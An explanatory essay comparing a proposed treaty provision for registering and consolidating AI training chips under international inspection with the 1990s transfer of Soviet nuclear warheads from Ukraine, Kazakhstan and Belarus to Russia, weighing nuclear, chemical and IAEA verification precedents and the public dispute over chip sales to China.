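# How consolidating AI chips would differ from moving Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia after 1991

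## What was moved to Russia after 1991, and what is proposed for AI chips

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, most of its nuclear weapons were in Russia, but thousands were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. By the end of 1996, those three countries had sent every warhead on their territory to Russia, leaving it the only Soviet successor state with nuclear weapons. Bringing scattered items into fewer, declared and guarded places in this way is usually called consolidation.

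*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states find the processors on which companies train and run AI models, register them and keep them under inspection. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, and they base much of their proposal on nuclear arms control. In their draft, consolidation often means only declaring a building where the chips already are and letting inspectors in, whereas the Soviet warheads had to be moved.

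### The warheads outside Russia

Strategic warheads are for long-range missiles and bombers. Tactical warheads are for shorter-range battlefield, naval and air-defense weapons, such as artillery shells and torpedoes. Outsiders knew the strategic arsenal fairly well, because Washington and Moscow had exchanged data on it for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991. Soviet officers would neither confirm nor deny anything about tactical weapons, so every figure for them is an estimate.

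In *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, the analyst Robert Norris estimated the operational arsenal at 27,000 weapons in January 1992, 77 percent of them in Russia. The table below gives his estimates for the other three countries, with the three combined in the bottom row.

| Country | Strategic | Ground forces | Air defense | Air force | Navy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,750 | 600 | 125 | 1,050 | 500 | 4,025 |
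| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Belarus | 100 | 0 | 0 | 575 | 150 | 825 |
| All three | 3,250 | 600 | 125 | 1,625 | 650 | 6,250 |

Kazakhstan's zeros do not mean that it never had tactical weapons. Russian officials had recently announced that the last of them were gone.

Norris's total for Ukraine looks a little low beside later accounts. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, gives about 1,900 strategic and 2,500 tactical warheads. Budjeryn (2022), in *Proliferation and Succession*, gives 1,240 warheads on missiles, about 600 nuclear cruise missiles for bombers and some 2,600 tactical weapons. The missile figure matches Ukraine's 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each (780) and 46 SS-24s with ten each (460). The overall total depends on how many cruise missiles one assumes per bomber, since each of Ukraine's 44 bombers could carry between six and twelve.

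START I's counting rules credited bombers with fewer weapons than they carried, as De Andreis and Calogero (1995) explain in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*. Under those rules, the three countries had a total of 2,982 strategic warheads in September 1990. The rules account for part of the gap between that number and the higher later ones. New deployments account for the rest, since the Soviet army was still sending missiles to Belarus and bombers to Ukraine in 1991.

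Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, plus an estimated 370 cruise missiles for its 40 bombers, or about 1,410 warheads in all. Belarus had 81 mobile SS-25 missiles with one warhead each. With Ukraine's 1,840 or 1,900, the three countries had between 3,300 and 3,400 strategic warheads.

"A few thousand warheads" fairly describes the strategic weapons alone. Including tactical weapons roughly doubles the number, to 6,250 on Norris's figures and perhaps 6,700 on the higher Ukrainian figures. These totals exclude warheads the army had brought home earlier, including some 3,000 from Eastern Europe.

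### How and when they left

According to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995), the Soviet army had begun to pull tactical weapons back to Russia before the Union fell, but had not started to withdraw strategic ones. De Andreis and Calogero think that the warheads in Armenia and Azerbaijan left well before August 1991, because of the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and that those in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left soon after that month's failed coup. In September, President George Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and Mikhail Gorbachev made a matching pledge a few days later. By January 1992, according to Norris, only Russia, Ukraine and Belarus still had tactical weapons.

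Three agreements set the terms for the warheads still outside Russia. The former republics agreed at Alma-Ata on 21 December 1991 that the tactical warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would go to Russia by 1 July 1992. At Minsk on 30 December, they put the strategic forces under a joint command and set the end of 1994 as the date by which Ukraine would be rid of all nuclear weapons. In the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet Union's duties under START I, and the last three promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus joined in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine did not join until 5 December 1994, when it also received the security assurances of the Budapest Memorandum.

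Ukraine nearly failed to keep to the schedule for moving tactical weapons to Russia. On 12 March 1992, when about half the weapons had gone, President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the shipments, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons it received. Shipments resumed about a month later, after Ukraine dropped its demand for international supervision of the dismantling and Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe it.

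According to Pifer, Kravchuk told reporters in Washington on 6 May that about half the weapons had left. The next day he said that all of them had, except those of the Black Sea Fleet, which Russia and Ukraine both claimed. Pifer writes that either Kravchuk's defense ministry had not kept him up to date or Russian units had taken the weapons out without telling his government.

De Andreis and Calogero also date the end of the tactical withdrawal to early May, almost two months ahead of the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia*, a 2004 briefing for the US Congress, gives a later date, with all the tactical weapons in Russian storage by the end of 1992. The two dates don't strictly conflict, because weapons moved by May would also be in Russia at the end of the year. The disputed weapons of the Black Sea Fleet may explain the difference, but this is a guess.

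The strategic warheads took four more years to move. Kazakhstan finished first. By June 1994, its 40 bombers, their cruise missiles and the first 120 missile warheads were in Russia. Kozaryn (1997), in *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations*, an American military news report, says the country became free of nuclear weapons in 1995.

Ukraine negotiated the longest. In January 1994 Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement with Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, agreeing to send every strategic warhead to Russia in return for security assurances, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and help with the cost of scrapping the missiles. Russia had received 360 warheads by the end of September 1994, and the last warhead had left Ukraine by 1 June 1996.

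Belarus had the least to move and the friendliest relations with Moscow, but it finished last. It had sent 45 of its 81 missiles to Russia by the autumn of 1994 and had promised to send the rest by the end of 1995. The last ones left in November 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Russia planned to add the Belarusian missiles and the Kazakh bombers to its own forces rather than destroy them. Ukraine's missiles mostly stayed behind without their warheads, and Ukraine was still destroying silos in 2001. De Andreis and Calogero report that in the mid-1990s Russia's nuclear forces were spread over more than 100 sites, while the American arsenal occupied about a dozen. The transfers reduced the number of countries with Soviet warheads from four to one, but consolidating the weapons within Russia was a separate and slower job.

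### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed mainly for training and running AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it does its task well. Running a trained model is called inference. Both consist of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

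Chips differ greatly in speed, so Scher and colleagues measure their combined computing capacity in units based on Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so a building with 1,000 H100-equivalents may contain far fewer than 1,000 chips.

The draft applies to covered chip clusters. A cluster is a set of chips that can work on one job, and it is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to share a workload. Three servers of eight H100s each in one building exceed the threshold, as does a single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia machine about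 the size of a large cupboard. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident.

The number 16 comes from the training limits elsewhere in the draft. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, working in a faster 8-bit format and busy half the time, would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. It would reach the lower limit in about 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the upper one.

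### Article V of the draft

Under Article V, "Chip Consolidation", each state would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate its covered clusters, move them into facilities it has declared, and hand over a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, and any serial numbers, as well as the connections between them. States would have to update it at least every 90 days, and they could not split a cluster into smaller lots to get under the threshold.

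The register would go to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council would oversee the agency, and its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. For comparison with the proposed deadline, the withdrawal of tactical warheads from Ukraine reportedly ended about four and a half months after the Alma-Ata meeting, but the army had started early and knew where all the warheads were.

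Inspectors would have physical access to the declared facilities. The draft's rule of thumb is that a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. States would not be allowed to spread their chips over more sites than inspectors can cover, and the Technical Body could require them to concentrate further. Inspectors could also watch the consolidation as it happens, ask for records of who had the chips at each stage, and carry out challenge inspections, which one state requests when it suspects another of a violation. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need to be on site continuously for chip-use verification, which means determining whether a chip is, for example, training a new model or running an existing one.

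Once the chips are in the register, a state would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for approval, except in emergencies. A broken chip would count as a working one until the Technical Body had certified its destruction. Chips could be destroyed only under supervision, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. Stocks below the threshold could stay outside the system as long as their owners did not combine them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for forbidden training.

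The chips would stay in private hands. Large data centers, including those of the biggest companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), would stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this much of a burden, since cloud customers already work that way. They do mention that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

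Scher and colleagues want the chips in declared places so that inspectors can check that a chip is doing permitted work or is switched off, and so that other states can disable it if its host cheats. This reduces the danger of breakout, in which a state leaves the agreement, openly or in secret, and reaches the forbidden result before others can respond. Consolidation might be unnecessary if chips had secure built-in mechanisms for remote monitoring, but Scher and colleagues see none ready for use and adopt an estimate that a good one would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they know of no workable alternative to consolidation except destroying the chips.

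The deadline is open to argument even among supporters. A version of the same commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It considers a staged approach, with 10 days for data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and smaller ones later. This would allow time to increase the number of inspectors but, according to the commentary, would also give anyone who wanted to hide chips more time to do so.

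Researchers at one institute proposed all of this, and no state has adopted it. Scher and colleagues concede in their abstract that the political will does not yet exist. They list the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as precedents for Article V. They do not list the removal of the warheads to Russia, even though the Lisbon Protocol tied it to START I.

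The transfer of Soviet warheads to Russia would be a natural precedent for consolidating AI chips, but the two differ in at least five ways. First, Russia took in about 6,000 warheads from three countries that had no plants to build more, whereas factories continue to produce chips. Second, only the uranium in a warhead had a market price, while a chip earns money for its owner as long as it runs. Third, chips are dual-use, and the same chip can switch between civilian and dangerous purposes in an afternoon. Fourth, Russia was the obvious custodian in 1991, meaning the body that physically holds, guards and maintains the items. Article V provides no equivalent for chips, which would stay with their present owners under supervision. Fifth, the command system for Soviet nuclear weapons ran from Moscow, but operational control of a chip, the ability to run a workload on it, may belong to a remote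 customer.

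## The case for treating nuclear consolidation as a precedent for chips

Supporters of an AI agreement look to nuclear arms control despite these differences because rival states have more practice at checking on each other there than in any other field. But the first argument for consolidating chips is that inspectors cannot check how anyone is using a chip until they know where it is, and this would be true even without the Soviet precedent.

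### Why inspectors would have to find the chips first

Scher and colleagues start by observing that a company needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips to train a leading AI model. A government that can account for those chips can therefore limit the scale of training.

Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the world's stock. Factories make chips so quickly that the existing stock will soon be a small share of the total. But Scher and colleagues estimate that a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, however many other chips were monitored.

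Relying on owners to come forward would be easier politically, but some would refuse. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Remote monitoring would make the search less important. With new software, the security features in modern AI chips could report where a chip is and what it is running. But an owner could decline to install the software. Scher and colleagues also doubt that today's chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government, so they want inspectors on site.

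This argument more directly supports finding chips than moving them. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents are the main ones that would have to move, because inspectors could not guard and watch so many small sites.

States could also destroy the chips and close the factories. A cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other states far more warning. Scher and colleagues accept less warning because they want people to keep using existing AI and are optimistic that inspections, backed by a will to enforce the rules, would be enough. Anyone less optimistic about inspections would have reason to prefer destruction.

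The case for this precedent assumes that dangerous training needs many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If so, the smallest cluster capable of dangerous training would shrink at the same rate. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

### The precedents in the draft agreement

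Scher and colleagues support Article V with earlier treaties in which even rivals started by declaring what they owned. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers listed their largest warships and the tonnage of each, and promised to notify one another when they replaced a ship. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified side agreement.

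Other precedents concern inspection. START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Because most data centers are private, Scher and colleagues also point to a 1998 US law that made American companies comply with the chemical treaty.

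The support for consolidation itself is weaker. To justify keeping AI chips apart from other computers, Scher and colleagues cite a START I rule that made long-range missiles easier to monitor by banning them from space-launch sites. But the rule separated two kinds of rocket and did not bring scattered items into fewer places. The removal of the Soviet warheads, which they leave out of this list, would be a closer match.

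Scher and colleagues do discuss the Soviet collapse under another article, on monitoring AI researchers. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American program to secure Soviet weapons and from 1994 kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. They see it as a model for AI researchers who might lose their jobs under the agreement.

### Comparing chips with uranium

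IAEA inspection looks most like what the draft would do to chips, because reactors and enrichment plants keep running while inspectors watch them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) works out the comparison in an appendix.

Producing enriched uranium and developing an AI model are both long, difficult and expensive, which gives regulators places to watch. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the proportion of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. At a low proportion the uranium can fuel a power station, and at a high proportion it can go into a bomb. In AI, factories make chips, and data centers use them to train models whose abilities may fall below or above some dangerous level. Sastry and colleagues note that governments already track uranium through records,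 serial numbers, export controls and inspections, and suggest that similar methods might work for chips.

Proponents think chips would be easier to consolidate in one respect. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

Sastry and colleagues call the analogy imperfect and give several reasons:

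- Enriched uranium has fewer uses than a capable AI model.
- Chips do not emit radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they detect nuclear material.
- Anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can skip the training and run the model on far fewer chips. Bomb designs are less useful to a thief, who would still need the uranium.
- Governments built the nuclear rules over decades, mostly in reaction to crises, and the result is a patchwork.

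The problem of released parameters has grown since. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. They concede that no agreement could stop people from using these models, and instead propose banning further training of them above 10²³ FLOP.

Sastry and colleagues also point out that chips do the processing, whereas uranium is the material processed. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant. If so, the nearest counterpart to a Soviet warhead is a finished AI model rather than a chip. Inspecting enrichment plants would then be a closer precedent for Article V than shipping warheads to Russia.

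They call the nuclear system a "proof of concept" that institutions can govern a sought-after dual-use technology worldwide. They think the system is probably part of the reason there has been no nuclear terrorism, but they do not try to estimate how large a part.

### How well nuclear inspections have worked

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the record in more detail, covering three types of agreement. Baker did the work mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The table shows the strongest system that states have widely used for each type.

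| Type of agreement | Strongest system | Known record |
|---|---|---|
| Promises not to acquire nuclear weapons | IAEA inspection of declared facilities, with wider access under an Additional Protocol | Detected undeclared activities in Iran |
| US limits with the Soviet Union and Russia | Data exchange, on-site inspection and satellites | One US accusation of serious secret cheating, over a banned Russian missile |
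| Bans on nuclear tests | A worldwide network of 300 sensor stations | Detected all six known North Korean tests |

Baker found no known major failure by any of these systems. This is limited evidence that they work, because governments have seldom put them to the test. Iran is the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons under an Additional Protocol. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed.

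Weaker systems did fail. Under its older agreements, the IAEA checked the sites that a state declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while such agreements were in force. Iraq came close to making a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to declared ones. The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. This history supports Scher and colleagues on the need to search for chips, since inspectors who see only what owners declare can miss a project next door.

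Baker then asks what the record means for rules on large-scale AI training, assuming that mechanisms built into the chips would do much of the monitoring. Baker lists the objections that governments raised in nuclear negotiations, decides which would come up again for AI, and looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame something at least as difficult.

Governments may not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Companies may worry that inspectors will steal their secrets, but under New START, a 2010 US-Russian treaty, inspectors counted a missile's warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker also roughly estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

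Baker's "qualified optimism" depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop affordable, secure ways to check chips while protecting users' data. Governments would have to set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend once there was political will. The IAEA developed this way, starting with research reactors, expanding to all of a country's declared nuclear facilities during the 1960s, and looking for undeclared ones only after the failure in Iraq. Baker calls the preparations "tall orders", and adds that states may accept less expense and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons as long as they see AI as a lower security priority.

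By late 2025, engineers had not made the progress that Baker's plan required. The estimate that secure built-in monitoring would take two to five years to develop came from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne and colleagues. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and restarted the two-to-five-year estimate from that point. Once the technology was developed, manufacturers would still have to produce new chips or refit old ones. Scher and colleagues think refitting could take one to two years if authorities are already tracking the chips. Consolidation would therefore make it quicker to install the built-in monitoring that Baker had in mind.

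Scher and colleagues also plan the political preparation. The United States and China would begin by sharing information about AI developments. They would then exchange confidential annual reports that included the location and capacity of data centers, and would test inspection methods before the full agreement took effect. This gradual approach fits Baker's history better than Article V and its 120-day deadline would on their own.

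### The argument from the withdrawal itself

None of these precedents involves states gathering up scattered weapons, so the withdrawal of Soviet warheads to Russia is an attractive addition. A supporter of chip consolidation might argue from it as follows.

Nobody had planned for Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to become independent countries with nuclear weapons on their soil. The Soviet army had deployed the warheads across a single state, which then broke up. Companies also chose where to install the AI chips they bought for business reasons that had nothing to do with arms control.

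Scher and colleagues believe that the political will for an AI agreement is missing but would appear if leaders understood the danger. Only ten months after START I was signed, three new countries promised in the Lisbon Protocol to give up nuclear weapons. This shows that governments can agree within months on things that nobody had on the agenda a year earlier, though in this case it took the collapse of a superpower.

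Russia had all the warheads within five years of the Soviet collapse, despite considerable distrust, including the dispute over the Black Sea Fleet and Kravchuk's halt to the shipments. Good relations with Moscow do not seem to have sped up the withdrawal much, since Belarus was on better terms with Russia than Ukraine was, yet finished about five months later.

The transfer of Soviet warheads to Russia counts against the claim that states will never hand over dangerous items while they distrust each other. Supporters of Article V most need to answer that claim, because the main parties would be Washington and Beijing, which distrust each other. One success cannot show that consolidation usually works.

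The shipments also went ahead without perfect verification, since Ukraine gave up its demand for international supervision. Governments might likewise start to register and gather chips while the methods for checking their use are still crude. The analogy is weak in one respect, because Ukraine was giving up its weapons and had less to lose from a Russian breach than the United States or China might lose from a secret AI project.

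Finally, Ukraine bargained before it gave up its strategic warheads, and Scher and colleagues suggest inducements for chip owners too. Governments could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into a monitored building. They could also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere.

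## The case against the precedent

Some critics of the nuclear precedent think any comparison between AI and nuclear weapons misleads people. Others, most prominently the head of Nvidia, say chips are commercial products that have nothing in common with weapons. A critic could also accept nuclear history as a guide but think the Soviet warheads are the wrong example from it.

### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

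Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, and followed up the references in what she found. She kept a work only if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She sorts the works by the problem they address:

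- The early years of a powerful technology. Several authors study the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control after the war.
- International security. Some authors borrow ideas about arms races and deterrence, and others want governments to restrict the supply of chips as they restrict the ingredients of bombs.
- International institutions and agreements. Many authors discuss the IAEA as a model for an AI agency, and others look at arms control treaties.
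- Safety rules within a country. Authors study how regulators oversee nuclear power stations and who pays after an accident.

Hatz cites critics who point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. AI also develops quickly and unpredictably. Governments disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

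Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, and examples of failed policies to avoid. It also makes bold proposals more respectable, because leaders in the 1940s seriously discussed giving up national control of nuclear technology. The comparison can help in these ways even if AI is not much like a bomb. Researchers also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

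This is a good reply to people who want to drop the comparison, but it gives little support to Article V. To argue that states can gather chips because they once gathered warheads is to transfer a policy from one field to the other, and Hatz agrees that this requires close similarity. The 43 works she selected also don't measure expert opinion, since she left out any that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. She covers the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START, but not the removal of the Soviet warheads.

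Hatz's review includes a failed attempt at something similar to consolidation. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, an international organization would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. Supporters of chip consolidation who cite the success of the 1990s should also consider this failure. A country behind in AI might well suspect that an agreement would keep it behind. Scher and colleagues propose giving China a veto equal to America's, which partly answers this worry, but smaller countries would have no veto.

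*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, puts more weight on who owns the technology. Governments develop and closely guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI, and the American armed forces now depend heavily on civilian technology. McNamara therefore expects Washington to hesitate over strict rules that might make it lose its lead. He adds that people can copy much of AI fairly easily once someone has paid to invent it, which is not true of nuclear weapons. Governments also took about 25 years after the first bombs to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force.

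McNamara still thinks governments could track chips as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and license risky AI development as they license nuclear energy. He also recommends a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary first step and keeps trying to persuade the others to follow.

Bush and Gorbachev's matching pledges in 1991 worked in much this way. This part of the warhead history could apply to AI even if chips don't resemble warheads. But both presidents still had thousands of strategic warheads in case the other cheated, and a country that slowed its AI work might have no comparable fallback.

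### The dispute over selling chips to China

In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposed the sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), he went on to imagine the seller boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

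In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Amodei's comparison to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who called it "lunacy". Patel then suggested enriched uranium as a comparison, since it also has good and bad uses, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". In May, Huang added that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own children, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*.

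That is a good reason not to treat every graphics processor as a weapon, but Scher and colleagues do not propose doing so. Most of those billion people presumably have one processor in a home computer, and a single home processor is far below the draft's threshold.

Huang's more serious argument to Patel was that withholding chips from China would not work. Patel cited estimates that China can produce only about a tenth as much computing capacity as the United States. Huang answered that China has abundant energy and can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Patel also asked why computing power should not count as a weapon if it can run a model that finds flaws in all American software. Huang did not deny the danger, but replied that researchers and governments should talk to make sure nobody uses the technology that way, and that the United States should stay ahead.

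If Huang is right about China's capacity, export controls will not be enough, and an agreement with China becomes more important. He told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should try to agree on what not to use AI for. Such an agreement would be worth little unless each side could check how the other was using its chips, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to do that.

By December 2026 Huang sounded less like a seller of ordinary goods. In prepared remarks to members of Congress, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he said that "national security must set the boundaries" for access to advanced technology. Lawmakers were asking him about the suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, so he may have been stressing Nvidia's compliance with the law more than changing his mind.

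Both men have money at stake. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Huang can sell more chips if governments restrict them less, though it also quotes a business professor who thinks his optimism is genuine. According to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*, Huang lobbied intensely for the H200 sales, on which the US government takes a 25 percent fee.

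Anthropic sells AI models, and Chinese developers would be weaker competitors with fewer chips. Huang complained to Patel that one layer of the AI industry was losing a whole market for the benefit of another. But Amodei's remarks are harder to explain by business interest alone because he was also criticizing Nvidia, which, along with Microsoft, had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

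Amodei's comparison is about handing a dangerous item to a rival, and Huang's reply is about who should be free to buy one. Neither man was talking about consolidation. Patel's suggestion of uranium as a comparison is more useful. Utilities buy uranium fuel on a commercial market, and inspectors still keep track of it, so chips can also be sold commercially and still be inspected. The commercial objection has more force as a point about cost, because governments would be interfering with equipment that private owners earn a living from.

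### Closer precedents than the warheads

Soviet warheads belonged to a government, had one purpose, and could sit in storage without anyone losing sales. AI chips have to keep working for their owners, so the best precedent would be one in which inspectors monitor working equipment in private industry, and there are at least two candidates.

The first is civil nuclear safeguards, under which the operator of a power station or enrichment plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material. The government reports these accounts to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them against their own measurements. Cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved material between inspections. The plant keeps running throughout, as a large data center would under Article V.

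Safeguards also fall short as a model in other ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspection only of members without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which may keep theirs, voluntarily open selected civilian sites to inspectors, but they are the two countries that would most need inspecting under an AI agreement.

Speed is another difficulty. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. The hidden cluster in Scher and colleagues' example would reach the draft's training limit in less than half that time. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues more broadly that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences but spreads so much faster that treaties may be too slow.

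Several authors in Hatz's review add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. The point about software applies less to Article V, because inspectors would start by counting physical chips.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the first of these problems because it imposes the same duties on all members, including the United States and China. It also regulates private industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Companies that handle more than certain quantities of such chemicals have to declare them and may have to admit inspectors. Smaller users are exempt, as owners of a few chips would be under the draft.

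Chemical inspectors have an easier task in one way, however, because the convention bans chemical weapons outright, so a single hidden shell is a violation. The AI agreement would permit training up to a limit, so its inspectors would have to find out how much computation a job had used. A finished training run leaves nothing on a chip like the residue that chemical inspectors can sample at a plant. AI inspectors would depend on records that the owner might have altered, or on monitoring while the job was running.

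Scher and colleagues can accept most of this criticism, since they already rely on both these precedents. Many of the writers Hatz reviews also prefer combining features of several institutions to copying one. But neither safeguards nor chemical inspections involved collecting thousands of items from reluctant holders by a deadline. Owners of small clusters might have to give up physical possession of their chips, and the warhead withdrawal is a better guide to that step than to the inspections that would follow.

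### When inspectors learn too much

In August 2026 Daley argued in War on the Rocks, an American publication on military strategy, that the problems of verification in AI make one another worse. Daley begins with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would reduce doubt, but also give each side chances to spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

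Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. To check that a run stayed within its limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. The answers would also help a rival work out how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power, which sites did military work, and how its best laboratory trained models. If a government withheld some of this information, the other side would have more reason to suspect cheating. Opponents of the agreement could then use the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

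AI may make the problem worse, because software that helps monitors spot a forbidden run can also extract secrets from records that look harmless. A government would have to worry that a rival might store the data and learn more from it years later with better software.

The amount of exposure depends partly on the technology. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large and easy to recognize, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections. Daley places AI data centers between the two, because they are large industrial sites but the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work.

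Ukraine gave away few secrets by sending Soviet warheads back to Russia, because Russian laboratories had designed them. But an inspector from a rival country could learn a great deal inside a data center. This objection to the warhead precedent seems the hardest to answer.

The best available reply is to design inspections that reveal less, as New START did by letting countries cover their warheads. Daley wants the same for AI and calls it "filterability". Monitors would receive only the information that shows compliance, and the inspected country could check what they had collected and kept. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Governments could begin by counting chips, which would expose much less than examining their workloads. But they could not learn from a count alone whether anyone was training a forbidden model.

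Even good inspections would not give governments a reason to sign an agreement. Some nuclear treaties depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. Daley doubts that a country that expects advanced AI to give it a lasting monopoly would accept similar limits. Scher and colleagues would reply that superhuman AI endangers whoever builds it, so a monopoly would not be safe. Nuclear precedents cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how dangerous AI is.

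### The facts on which the two sides disagree

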